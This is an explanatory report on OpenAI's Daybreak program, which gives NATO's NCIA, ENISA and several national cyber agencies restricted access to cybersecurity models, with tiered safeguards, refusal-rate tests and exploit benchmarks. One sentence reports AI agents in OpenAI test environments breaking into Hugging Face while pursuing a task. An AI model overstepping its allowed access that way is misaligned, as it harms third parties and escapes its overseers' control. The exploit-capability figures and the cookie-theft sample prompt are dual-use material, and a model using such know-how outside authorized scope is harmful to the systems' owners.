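# OpenAI's Cybersecurity Model Access for NATO and Allied Cyber Agencies (November 2026)

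## What OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026

NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, uses restricted AI models from the American company OpenAI to help protect its computer networks. The main public account is OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, posted on its website on 17 November 2026. According to the post, NATO's core institutions get "advanced cybersecurity models" through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's shared IT and communications systems. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also has access, as do Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

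Access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for giving vetted defenders its cybersecurity models and tools. OpenAI says the program is for "authorized security work", which covers reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, checking whether suspected weaknesses are real, and writing and testing fixes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026), the fullest press report of the post, also covers OpenAI's examples, including software flaws that European agencies found with the models' help and a NATO exercise called Crossed Swords, where participants used Daybreak to build AI agents (programs in which a model works through a long task step by step). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the aim was to help defenders "find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them", as quoted in Fox and Lion's *NATO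 uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

### Why OpenAI restricts these models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Most begin as ordinary programming mistakes, such as a login page that malfunctions when someone enters a very long password. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the flaw, for instance by entering a long password designed to make the page let the attacker in.

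OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan for AI in cyber defense, starts from the problem that AI capabilities which help defenders find and repair flaws also let malicious actors attack more targets, with less skill. Defenders and attackers need much the same skill to find a vulnerability. Both read the code, guess where it might fail and test the guess.

A harmless example shows why the problem is hard to solve with filters. Suppose a hospital's system administrator has just installed a patch, a corrected version of some server software, and asks a chatbot to help check that it works. The direct test is to send the server the malformed input that used to break it and see whether the server now rejects it. To help, the model has to write that input, which is an exploit, or most of one. If the patch works, the input does nothing to the hospital's server, but it still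 works on every server that hasn't been patched. An attacker targeting one of those servers could send the chatbot the administrator's request word for word.

Security people call this a dual-use request because it could serve either defense or attack. A company that sees only the text of the request has no good way to tell whether an administrator or an attacker sent it. Answering every such request would help some attackers, but refusing them all would deny help to defenders, who have far more flaws to check than their staff can handle. For ordinary users, OpenAI accepts the risk of refusing some legitimate requests. Its models decline certain cybersecurity requests, and filters outside the models stop others.

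The solution is to look beyond the text of the request to who is asking and what they have permission to test. A user's authorized scope is the systems they may test and the actions they may take. The hospital administrator's scope covers the hospital's own servers but not those of the clinic next door, even if the administrator means well. Scope can also limit how the tester works. For example, an employer might allow a test that proves a flaw exists but forbid copying patient records to demonstrate it. OpenAI relies on this idea when it writes of "authorized" work, and security testers used it long before language models existed.

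OpenAI has described these conditions on access in similar terms several times. When it announced Daybreak, it said that "those same capabilities can be misused" and that the program therefore adds verification, safeguards and accountability (DIGIT, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). In April 2026 it argued for tiered access based partly on the user's identity, with oversight and ways to detect misuse (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). Daybreak accordingly has a lower tier, Daybreak Blue, with general-purpose models and fewer cybersecurity blocks, and a higher tier, Daybreak Red, reserved for advanced work such as validating exploits and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's consent).

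The models' recent progress explains much of the urgency. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In these challenges, the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol finished 7, by OpenAI's count. These are practice targets, and real networks usually have people watching them who can respond. Still, giving people access to a model that can complete a 32-step attack carries more risk than giving them one that can only explain basic security concepts.

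The US government also helps decide who gets such models. In early June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on the most cyber-capable models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic and barred foreign nationals from using them. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after an 18-day worldwide shutdown, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. The White House had also limited OpenAI's then-newest model to a small group of approved American firms. Such restrictions could matter as much as any part of OpenAI's vetting to an agency like the NCIA, which has staff from across the alliance.

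### What kind of document the post is

OpenAI published the post in the Global Affairs section of its site. The post is the company's account of its own work with governments, and it commits neither side to anything. Like any supplier's description of a prominent customer, it is probably accurate in what it states but selective, since OpenAI chose the examples.

Dylan Browne, general manager of the NCIA, which is the customer, contributed supporting remarks, so a responsible NATO official is on the record that the work exists. Some of his remarks are more guarded than one might expect in a supplier's announcement. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) highlights his statement that wider use would teach the agency how the costs of AI models behave, and so help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". To me, that doesn't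 sound like how someone would describe a settled long-term purchase.

 

RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Dës Technologië stäerken eis Cyber-Resilienz* (2026) carried a statement, attributed to NATO, that the technology strengthens the alliance's resilience and helps protect critical infrastructure at a new speed and scale. The wording closely matches Browne's, so the statement repeats Browne's remarks rather than separately confirming them.

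Much of the work was already under way when OpenAI published the post, and some had already been announced. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI said it would offer Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to defend civilian infrastructure, and by November it described the Ukrainian ministry as a current user. The trade press had covered the Crossed Swords exercise two weeks before the post. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) described it as training in offensive cyber operations, which readers of OpenAI's post could easily miss because the post's title is about cyber defenses. OpenAI also described its NATO work as already under way, writing that it "works with" the NCIA and that NATO "has used" the models.

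Several news outlets reported the announcement differently. RTL Lëtzebuerg presented the cooperation with NATO as something for the future. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) refers to an agreement ("accordo") in its headline, but its summary describes the alliance's use of the models as still to come. OpenAI and the NCIA must have agreed on something, if only terms of use, but neither has published it.

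### "Advanced" and "most advanced"

Defense One, an American military news outlet, headlined its story *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI itself describes what NATO gets as "advanced cybersecurity models", without the "most".

The extra word matters because OpenAI has more than one cybersecurity offering, and the gap between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red is large. OpenAI does use the superlative in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, where it describes security firms called Daybreak Cyber Partners bringing its "most advanced cyber models" to their customers. Baker came close to it in the NATO announcement, with a remark that people who defend democracy should have the most advanced technology. The remark appears in Сучу (2026), *Учения у границ России*, a Russian translation of an article by Peter Suciu for the American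 magazine The National Interest, but it states a principle and does not identify a model. Tucker's headline may well be right, but OpenAI's wording is also consistent with NATO having only some of the strongest models, or only the general-purpose ones with fewer blocks.

The usage figure has been similarly altered in retelling. OpenAI reported that NATO had used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. "Up to" makes the figure a maximum, perhaps reached in only one month. The Russian version of Suciu's article gives it as roughly 300 billion every month, which is a much stronger claim.

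Even the maximum is hard to interpret. By the usual rule of thumb for English, 300 billion tokens is roughly 225 billion words, far more than any staff could read. But a model reviewing software reads a great deal of code, and an agent often rereads the same material at each step of a task, which can raise the count. The number is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many people used the models or how much they got done.

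### What OpenAI did not disclose

EconoTimes noted two gaps in OpenAI's account. OpenAI did not specify the period that the usage figure covers. OpenAI also cited a study by ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for EU institutions, in which software maintainers confirmed most of the suspected flaws they assessed. However, the study pooled results from several models, and OpenAI gave no separate confirmation rate for its own.

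Other basic facts are missing from the detailed reports of the post by EconoTimes, Zorz and Fox and Lion:

- the terms of any contract between OpenAI and the NCIA, including how long it runs and who answers for it if a model damages a system
- the price, or whether NATO pays at all (Browne's talk of optimizing costs suggests that it pays or expects to)
- the names of the models that NATO uses, and whether they belong to Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red
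- which bodies count as NATO's "core institutions", and how many people in them have access
- whether the US government had to approve the arrangement
- the classification level of the networks and data involved

Some of these omissions are unsurprising. Defenders rarely publish details of their tools because attackers could read them, and suppliers rarely publish their prices for large customers. Of the missing details, the classification level has the most history. Governments and alliances sort their networks by how secret the contents are, and in March 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was considering a contract to put its AI on NATO's networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first told employees that this meant classified networks. A spokesperson later corrected this to unclassified networks only, according to domain-b's *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks,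 source says*. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* added that the talks might end without a deal.

Neither OpenAI nor NATO has said whether the Daybreak arrangement grew out of those talks or whether the same limit applies to it. On unclassified networks, the models would mostly work with routine office systems and commercial software, and a leak or mistake would be embarrassing and perhaps damaging. If the models were used on classified networks, they could have access to the systems an adversary most wants to read, and the NCIA would have to decide where to run them and whether any OpenAI staff could see the data they process.

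## Which agencies take part and how they came to have access

Accounts of OpenAI's post identify six participants. The NCIA and ENISA belong to international organizations, and the rest are national bodies. Access means different things for each agency, largely because their jobs differ. The NCIA runs networks and has to defend them, while ENISA mostly helps others defend theirs.

| Participant | Whose systems it helps protect | What is public about its access | Who announced or described it |
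|---|---|---|---|
| NCIA (NATO) | NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies | Supplies models to NATO's "core institutions" | OpenAI and the NCIA's general manager |
| ENISA (EU) | EU countries and institutions, mainly as an adviser | Has used models to check software that EU institutions run | OpenAI, partly citing a report by ENISA and CERT-EU |
| ANSSI (France) | The French state and critical services | Has access | OpenAI |
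| German national agency, unnamed | Not stated | Has access | OpenAI |
| CERT Polska (Poland) | Polish companies, public bodies and internet users | Has used models to check network equipment | OpenAI |
| Ministry of Digital Transformation (Ukraine) | Civilian infrastructure | Uses Daybreak, following an offer in September 2026 | OpenAI and a Ukrainian diplomat |

### The NCIA and NATO's own networks

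NATO has its own networks, separate from those of its members. Its political headquarters in Brussels, its military commands and its agencies need email, video calls and secure systems for sharing plans. The NCIA, which the allies set up in 2012, buys or builds much of this technology, runs it and defends it against intruders. Supplying AI models to the same offices extends that work.

The NCIA buys other cybersecurity services through a five-year framework with a budget of up to €500 million. It reviews a group of companies in advance and places individual orders with them as needs arise, so NATO doesn't have to run a full competition each time or commit to a fixed amount of work.

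For air command and control, by contrast, NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* describes contracts with Anduril, Palantir and Athea, which will each install their own system inside NATO. NATO will test the systems in realistic missions, take final offers and keep one.

Neither purchase shows the terms on which the NCIA gets OpenAI's models, but the air command contest is a precedent for the kind of supplier comparison Browne mentioned in OpenAI's post.

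The NCIA appointed Browne general manager on 12 December 2025 to succeed Ludwig Decamps (NCIA, 2025), less than three months before the press first reported OpenAI's interest in NATO work.

Some evidence of NATO's wider plans comes from outside OpenAI. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2 December 2026) reported that the alliance is using AI to hunt for weaknesses in its own systems. That fits OpenAI's description of the work, but it doesn't show how much of the hunting depends on OpenAI, since NATO buys from many suppliers.

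### Why NATO's access does not cover its members

The NCIA is responsible for much less than the networks of all 32 allies, though a reader could easily take OpenAI's description of its work with the agency, "helping protect Allied networks", to mean all of them. Each member country has its own ministries, armed forces and cyber agencies, and decides for itself which technology to buy.

OpenAI's separate listing of France, Germany and Poland matters because access through NATO does not extend to a member country's own agencies. If the NCIA gives a NATO command in Belgium access to OpenAI's models, a Portuguese officer posted there might use them at work. That would not allow the officer's colleagues at the defense ministry in Lisbon, or the people who protect Portugal's hospitals, to use them. Portugal would have to arrange its own access with OpenAI.

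The other members may still benefit indirectly. When a software company fixes a flaw that NATO's staff found, every customer who installs the fix is safer. Staff also take what they have learned home when their postings end. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI makes a similar point, crediting the NATO work with building expertise in multinational teams.

Participants used Daybreak during the Crossed Swords exercise, but that doesn't mean their home agencies have continuing access.

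### ENISA and the national agencies

ENISA, based in Athens, advises EU governments, helps them coordinate during large cyber incidents and helps develop EU cybersecurity policy. It doesn't run the networks of the European Parliament or the Commission, and CERT-EU handles attacks on them. OpenAI reports that ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. Given ENISA's role, this work is closer to research on shared software than to defending a particular network.

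ENISA is also outside NATO. The EU and NATO share most of their members, but Austria and Ireland, for example, belong only to the EU. Those countries can benefit from ENISA's use of the models without any connection to the NCIA's work.

Zorz reports that France's participant is ANSSI, the national agency for the security of information systems. ANSSI protects French government networks, sets security requirements for operators of critical services such as energy and water, and helps respond to serious attacks. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes gives an example of how ANSSI has used OpenAI's models.

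Even less is public about Germany. Zorz and EconoTimes mention a German national agency without naming it, and several German federal bodies have cybersecurity duties. The models' purpose would depend considerably on whether the agency protects government networks, investigates foreign hackers or does something else.

*'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) identifies CERT Polska as Poland's national cyber agency. CERT Polska is part of NASK, a state research institute, and handles incidents reported by companies, local authorities and ordinary internet users. Poland has separate response teams for its central government and its military, so access for CERT Polska needn't extend to either.

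The press accounts about ANSSI and the German agency are based solely on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI is also the source for the Polish work, but it describes specific flaws in MikroTik's network equipment and fixes that the manufacturer released, which other people can check.

### First reports: NATO and the Five Eyes

The Wall Street Journal first reported the possible contract for NATO's unclassified networks. Reuters followed on 3 March 2026, citing its own unnamed source. NATO did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says* (Sultan and Kalia, 2026).

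Days earlier, OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified network, after President Trump told the US government to stop working with Anthropic, which had objected to its models being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Altman told staff that the Pentagon deal was the right decision but very bad publicity in the short term.

OpenAI then published limits on the Pentagon's use of its systems, including a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Techzine also described a restriction to cloud infrastructure, with security-cleared employees involved. These conditions are part of the American deal, and NATO's may differ, particularly because a promise about the surveillance of Americans would do little for most of NATO's members.

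The November announcement may not have resulted from the March talks. The March reports concerned OpenAI's technology in general, and a contract to put AI on an organization's office network could cover drafting, translation and document search without including a cybersecurity model. Either side could have approached the other separately about giving the NCIA access to cybersecurity models.

OpenAI's first reported government briefings on a cybersecurity model began in Washington in April. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a 21 April event where OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had released to approved users the week before. About 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government attended. Most of them handled day-to-day security work, so the audience included likely users as well as policy officials.

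OpenAI's Sasha Baker told them the company wanted to work with departments on their most important uses and set up channels for sharing information about threats. OpenAI was also trying to get access for state governments. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that the company's approach would let smaller organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools.

That same week, OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It wanted to vet the partners and sign them up for the model. According to one source, OpenAI handled government applicants through the process it already had for companies. The Five Eyes includes two countries outside NATO, Australia and New Zealand, and leaves out most NATO members, so OpenAI's early approach to foreign governments followed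 America's closest intelligence ties more than NATO membership.

Axios was reporting on briefings and sign-up efforts. The story doesn't establish which of the four foreign partners went on to use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### The May offer to the European Union

By May, European officials were worried about being left behind. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, to only about 40 organizations. Governments feared that such models would let attackers find and exploit flaws sooner, and many had no way to examine one themselves.

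On 7 May, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Four days later, Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that the company planned to offer both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees EU rules for general-purpose AI models.

George Osborne made the offer in a letter to the Commission. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for working with governments. The letter presented OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan, and the Commission welcomed the offer, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026).

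OpenAI said its plan would give European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, as well as the AI Office, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber through a limited preview for vetted security teams (Quartz, 2026). National agencies like ANSSI and CERT Polska fit that description, so the May plan is the most likely public starting point for their access. OpenAI hasn't described the steps between the plan and the agencies' access, and some agencies may have applied on their own.

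OpenAI offered two kinds of access. A cybersecurity agency wants the model as a tool for finding flaws. The Commission wanted it, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, to "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns", which is closer to inspection. An official could learn what GPT-5.5-Cyber can do, and what OpenAI's safeguards block, without using it to protect a network.

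Osborne said in a statement that AI developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide what is safe, an argument that suited the inspectors. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be generous, since its main rival had been slower to reach terms. Regnier said the Commission was also talking to Anthropic, but those talks were at a "different stage".

Press accounts of the offer differ on whether OpenAI had already given the Commission access. Newman and Figueiredo wrote that OpenAI "plans to give" access and Cyber Daily that it "offers" access, while IAPP's headline, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, presents the access as already granted. Zorz's and EconoTimes's accounts of the November post list ENISA as a user but not the Commission or its AI Office. The Commission may have examined the model without becoming a regular user, or the offer may never have resulted in access.

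Three documents with similar titles are easy to confuse. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, from around the end of April, is OpenAI's general action plan. The EU Cyber Action Plan, from May, is OpenAI's offer to Europe. The *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the European Commission sent to EU member governments on 8 July, is a public policy document, not an agreement with OpenAI.

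NATO's leaders were meeting in Ankara that same day. The Next Web reported frustration among European allies, who wanted access to the most cyber-capable models and disliked depending on decisions in Washington to get it. The summit's official program barely addressed the subject.

Some observers had expected European governments to hold back from OpenAI for much the same reason. In March, Techzine argued that they would need significant compromises on data protection, running the models on European servers and how to leave if things went wrong. By September, OpenAI reported users in France, Germany and Poland. Perhaps those compromises happened. Security research may also be an easier place to start than office work, because a team can look for flaws in a commercial product without handing over government records.

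### The Ukraine agreement of September

Baker and Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, announced the offer of Daybreak to Ukraine on 23 September 2026, on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly.

OpenAI's partner is Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is best known for Diia, the app that Ukrainians use for official documents and public services. According to OpenAI, "Ukrainian teams" would get tools to find software vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes faster. OpenAI didn't promise to defend Ukrainian networks itself, and Ukrainian staff still have to choose what to check, judge the results and install the fixes.

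Stan, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI is giving Ukraine free access and that the deal includes the GPT-5.6 Sol model. No public information shows whether NATO pays for access or gets the same model.

The stated purpose is to defend civilian infrastructure. OpenAI pointed to nearly 6,000 cyber incidents that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, handled in 2025, linking to a Ukrainian government web page. The incidents included attacks on hospital systems, the energy sector and telecommunications. The total, about 16 a day, is a fair indication of how busy Ukraine's defenders are, but it does not measure damage, because a blocked intrusion and a regional power cut could each count as one incident.

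CERT-UA belongs to a different part of the government, the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection. OpenAI's use of CERT-UA's figures doesn't by itself show that the team's analysts have Daybreak accounts. The ministry could be sharing access with them, or with the companies that run power grids and phone networks.

On its face, the civilian limit rules out both protecting military networks and attacking Russian systems, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Ukraine's army shares a power grid with civilians, and a base may use the same model of router as a hospital. If a Ukrainian team finds a flaw in that router and the manufacturer fixes it, the base becomes safer too, and nobody would sensibly object to that. A flaw in equipment that Russia also uses is a more difficult case, because knowledge gained in defending a Ukrainian hospital could help someone break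 into a Russian network. A limit on purpose can forbid that second use, but the person who found the flaw will still know about it.

Baker justified the offer by saying that Ukraine "is already on the front line, and its defenders need support now". OpenAI says the arrangement went from offer to use within eight weeks.

### The allies OpenAI does not name

The accounts of the November post name national agencies from only three of NATO's 32 members, France, Germany and Poland. They name none from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain or Turkey. They also name none from Estonia, although it hosts the center that runs Crossed Swords.

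Those countries may still have access. OpenAI had already courted American, British and Canadian officials in April. In September it said that defenders in "other European countries" were using its cyber models, but it didn't name the countries or say whether the defenders worked for governments. Some allies might also prefer Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing had given more of them access to Mythos by the summer.

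An agency may have good reasons to keep its name off a supplier's list. ENISA and CERT Polska looked for flaws in products that many organizations use, so OpenAI could advertise their results once the fixes were out. An agency that uses the same models on its own government's networks would reveal weaknesses in those networks if it published its results.

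## The models and tools on offer

Daybreak gives users language models and tools for applying them to a codebase or a running system. An agency's access tier determines which models it can use and which requests those models will refuse.

### Two layers of blocking

OpenAI's system-level safeguards, which are filters outside the model, may block an ordinary customer's request for help with a security problem. If they don't, the model itself may still refuse.

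OpenAI can switch off a filter for a single customer. A model's refusals are harder to adjust because they come from its training, and reducing them reliably usually means training another version. Daybreak's tiers reflect this difference. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the August post that introduced them, Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Daybreak Red provides separate models, trained for cybersecurity, that refuse less.

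OpenAI acknowledges that its filters also block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Blue is meant to prevent many of these refusals. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders and lists uses such as code review, analysis of malicious software and checking that a patch works, which was the hospital administrator's problem. The August post says Blue has "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", so some lighter screening may remain.

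Even without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some dual-use requests. OpenAI gives the example of penetration testing on live production systems. Such a test looks much like a real attack, and a mistake could interrupt a service that people depend on. A security team with its employer's permission to run these tests would need Red.

### How often the models refuse

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measured how often each model complied with requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login check or turning a limited account into a more powerful one.

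| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by only half a percentage point. On requests this advanced, almost all the blocking came from the model's own refusals, which Blue leaves in place. Someone reviewing code or investigating a suspicious login would rarely send such requests. Removing the filters probably matters more for this kind of routine defensive work, but OpenAI's post includes no comparable figures for it.

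One of OpenAI's published sample prompts was a request for a program to bypass a Mac's password protection and read a browser's saved cookies, which can let someone into another person's accounts. A security tester might use such a program to show an employer what an intruder could steal. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, but GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol declined.

The test measures how often a model complies with requests, so a model whose exploits don't work could still score 100%. A high score also doesn't show that defenders are better off, because GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably comply just as readily if someone had stolen an approved user's account. This risk is one reason OpenAI has stricter admission rules for Red.

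GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on skill tests in August. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse on a test that also gave points for a good written report. OpenAI attributes this to the model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. Weak reports are a drawback in defensive work because software maintainers need to understand a flaw before they can fix it.

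GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test that leaves more of the target's protections on. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns instead of the standard 300. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to use more tokens. A team with Red access might therefore still prefer the general-purpose model for some jobs.

Outside the test suite, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google issued a fix. The security firm SpecterOps, which had early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so this result may not be typical.

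### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, 12 days before the NATO post. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model from September, with extra training in vulnerability research. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model that finds and validates flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set".

OpenAI first gave the model to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the narrow release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious users gained access to it.

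GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a summary of the announcement. In this test, an AI agent receives a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that lets it run code of its choosing on a practice system. The score is weak evidence of an ability to find flaws, because the agent starts with one. OpenAI said in August that it used its own implementation of the test, so the scores are better for comparing OpenAI's models with each other than with other companies' models.

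A much larger exercise involved Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline in which "scout" and "analyst" agents first search the code for possible flaws. Later stages check whether each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, meaning that it triggered the faulty behavior, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol developed 166 working exploits with the same research harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Because the harness was the same, the more than fivefold improvement must come mostly from the model.

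All 948 are local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. Such flaws matter a great deal to an organization like NATO because an intruder with one employee's stolen password could use them to reach more than that employee can see.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for model use, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. That figure excludes the time of the people who built the pipeline and of the Linux maintainers who have to deal with the results. A national cyber agency could still afford a similar search of software it depends on, and so could a hostile intelligence service if it had a model this good.

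People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The word "patched" in that headline overstates OpenAI's claim, which is that it "generated patches". A generated patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and administrators install it.

The Firefox results have better outside support. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix the flaws, rated all 81 as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known issues were worse than previously thought. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*.

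### From High to Critical

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what precautions they require. Its two main levels are High and Critical. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated the whole GPT-5.6 family High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating in August.

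GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical cyber threshold. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI uses this rating to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across multiple well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November.

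The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. A model this capable could cause harm before its release, for instance if someone stole a copy or a test went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task.

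Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after safety testing showed that it had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. The company then added precautions, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, on 3 September. The rating therefore delayed the release, but only briefly. OpenAI wrote the framework behind the rating, applies it and decides when the safeguards are good enough.

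GPT-6 Cyber has its own system card, which lists the AI security lab Irregular as an outside tester. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Riley reports that Irregular found the two "broadly comparable", except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks.

Irregular's separate evaluation of Astra, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, is also useful here because the models are so close. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Each had a goal that Irregular could check, and Irregular planted no flaws for the model to find. Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

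| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since Astra did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. The zeros in the last row are more important. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on the best-defended targets, called fully hardened. Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past such targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

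These results seem slightly at odds with a Critical rating that refers to "well-protected systems", but the two are compatible if a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, as is probably true of most good corporate networks. OpenAI may also have chosen the higher rating out of caution. On a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so not every skill useful to an attacker improved.

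Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. It is an outside check, but not one that OpenAI had no part in arranging.

### Codex Security, Red Team and Defense Factory

To find a flaw in a large program, a model needs access to the code, a safe place to run tests and a way to report the results. OpenAI supplies much of this through Codex, its system for letting a model work on software, and through three security tools. It presented two of them, Daybreak Red Team and Daybreak Defense Factory, on 12 November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026).

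| Tool | What it takes in | What it does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | A body of code | Looks for flaws and tests the likely ones in isolation | A proposed patch, with evidence |
| Daybreak Red Team | A system that the user has permission to test | Runs automated penetration tests | Weaknesses that the tests expose |
| Daybreak Defense Factory | Code and suspected flaws in it | Investigates the flaws, then develops and tests fixes | Fixes for staff to review |

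Codex Security first builds a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want from the software and how they might try to get it. Users can edit this model. According to the technology site TensorFeed, the tool then traces possible attack routes through the code and tests likely flaws in an isolated environment. It sends a patch and the supporting evidence to the customer's work-tracking system. Testing the flaws first is valuable because a tool that reports hundreds of suspected flaws without testing them can leave a small team worse off.

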